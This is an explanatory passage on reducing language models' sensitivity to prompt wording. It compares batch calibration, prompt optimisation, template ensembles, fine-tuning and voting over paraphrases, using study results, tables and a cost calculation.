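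$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\left[\log P(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log P(y\mid x_i)\right]$$

Suppose a model gives an email a 69% chance of being spam. The log probabilities are −0.37 for "spam" and −1.17 for "not spam". Subtracting the batch averages, −0.30 and −1.80, removes the prompt's bias towards "spam". The corrected scores are −0.07 and 0.63, so the email is now classified as "not spam".

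This method takes almost no extra computation and needs no correct answers, but it does need a fixed list of classes, access to the model's probabilities and a batch of similar inputs. Sadrieh describes an older version that replaces the batch with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and measures which answers the model favours. Neither version works for requests such as a poem or advice, which have no list of classes.

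### Searching for a better prompt

Prompt optimisation automates the search for a good template. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a typical procedure with 100 to 300 examples. The software tried a prompt on half of them, showed a language model the prompt and the failed questions, and asked for revised versions. The software chose among these versions by their accuracy on the other half and repeated the process for up to three rounds.

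A company that sorts thousands of emails can label a few hundred of them for this purpose, but an individual with one question can't.

The benefit of prompt optimisation is hard to predict. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models. Most models improved with at least one optimiser, but the best optimiser varied by model. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a prompt that does well on one benchmark often loses its advantage on another benchmark or with another model.

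The strongest models may gain little from prompt search. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found that it gave frontier reasoning models no statistically significant gain in accuracy. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model already got 60 out of 60. The study concludes that a better prompt can fix problems with how a model carries out a task but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

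Prompt optimisation also does nothing for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

### A comparison on 52 tasks

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *When Punctuation Matters*, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. They varied only the layout of the prompt, such as capitals, spacing and the numbering of options. They tested eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, and each prompt included two worked examples.

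For each method, they tested whether the spread between the best and worst of ten layouts was significantly smaller than with ordinary prompting.

| Method | Models with a smaller spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight models |
| Template ensembles | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Template ensembles average the probability of each answer over five layouts. *Mind Your Format* (2024), which introduced them, found that they raised accuracy. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement with Seleznyov and colleagues. *Mind Your Format* compared ensembles with the average layout, while Seleznyov and colleagues used the median. A few very bad layouts hardly affect the median but can pull down an ensemble's average.

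Fine-tuning with LoRA increased one model's spread. Adding a consistency loss gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than fine-tuning on varied layouts alone. Sensitivity-aware decoding, which replaces some of the prompt's tokens at random and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot, ranked last for performance.

Batch Calibration's advantage depended on the mix of classes in the data. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class account for 90% of the examples in each task, the method dropped from second to third in their performance ranking, behind ordinary prompting. Batch Calibration treats any strong preference for one class as a bias, even if that class really is more common. This could be a serious problem for a spam filter if nearly all the emails it receives are legitimate.

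New combinations of familiar layout features made little difference to fine-tuned models, but their accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting when the training examples came from another dataset.

Results also depended on how the system read the answer. When Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer, accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across layouts. When the system instead chose the most probable of the permitted answers, accuracy rose to 66% and the standard deviation fell to 1.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, however, Hua and colleagues found that ranking the options made Gemma-2's scores much less stable. The worked examples may explain the difference, since they show the model what form the answer should take.

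Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two larger models on ten of the tasks. Users can't always access these models' probabilities, so the ensemble used a majority vote over complete answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread | Average spread with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
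| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The larger models were much steadier, although the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases and barely changed average accuracy. This is the best evidence here that voting over different prompts still helps models stronger than Llama-2, but it covers only layout and short answers, and both models date from before 2026. Because the spread compares each layout's overall accuracy, it can also miss changes on individual questions that cancel out.

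### Paying per question or paying once

Voting over eleven wordings takes about eleven times as much computation as answering once, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. The system can process the wordings in parallel, so the wait needn't be eleven times as long.

Rewriting a prompt takes time, but may save some of it by helping the model answer faster. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), a system that rewrote questions in several languages had the lowest average response time of the methods compared, possibly because clearer questions led to shorter reasoning. Half of the questions took less than about 4.2 seconds, and 95% took less than 8.3.

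Training costs more at the start but adds nothing to each answer. If training costs $T$, an ordinary answer costs $c$ and the alternative is to vote over $n$ wordings, training becomes cheaper after

$$N=\frac{T}{(n-1)c}$$

questions. For example, if training costs \$5,000 and an answer costs half a cent, training becomes cheaper than voting over eleven wordings after 100,000 questions. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a small company's internal tool might never do so. The developer may also have to repeat the training for each new model, while the voting software can stay the same. The calculation assumes that both methods work equally well, and no study described here has compared them on the same open-ended requests.

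A system could save money by voting only when it helps. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) notes that stopping after two answers instead of five cuts the cost by a factor of at most 2.5, while skipping the vote saves the whole cost of voting. But it is hard to know when to skip it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two signals, agreement among the first few answers and the model's uncertainty about each token, and neither identified the questions on which voting would help.

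### A resilient system or a resilient model?

Users of a finished product don't need to care whether its resilience comes from the model's weights or the software around them. The product is resilient as a system if it gives good answers to every wording. Voting didn't achieve this for the 13B Llama model, whose average score fell.

Sadrieh points out that voting and rewriting don't alter the model, so its sensitivity to wording returns as soon as a developer removes them. A company that builds its own product on the same model would have to add and pay for its own voting or rewriting. Voting also doesn't provide the "more resilient LLMs" that Cao and colleagues called for.

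*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that Qwen3-30B often restated a garbled mathematics problem cleanly in its written reasoning before solving it. This resembles prompt rewriting, but the ability is part of the model, so it is available in any product that lets the model reason.

Outside testers can't always tell whether they are measuring the model alone or the model plus extra software. The operator of a commercial service may rewrite prompts without disclosing it, and *Compile as Hypothesis* reports that some gateways silently sent requests to a different model during outages. A test of such a service therefore measures the whole system as it was that day. To support a claim about the model itself, the developer would need to publish results both with and without the extra software.
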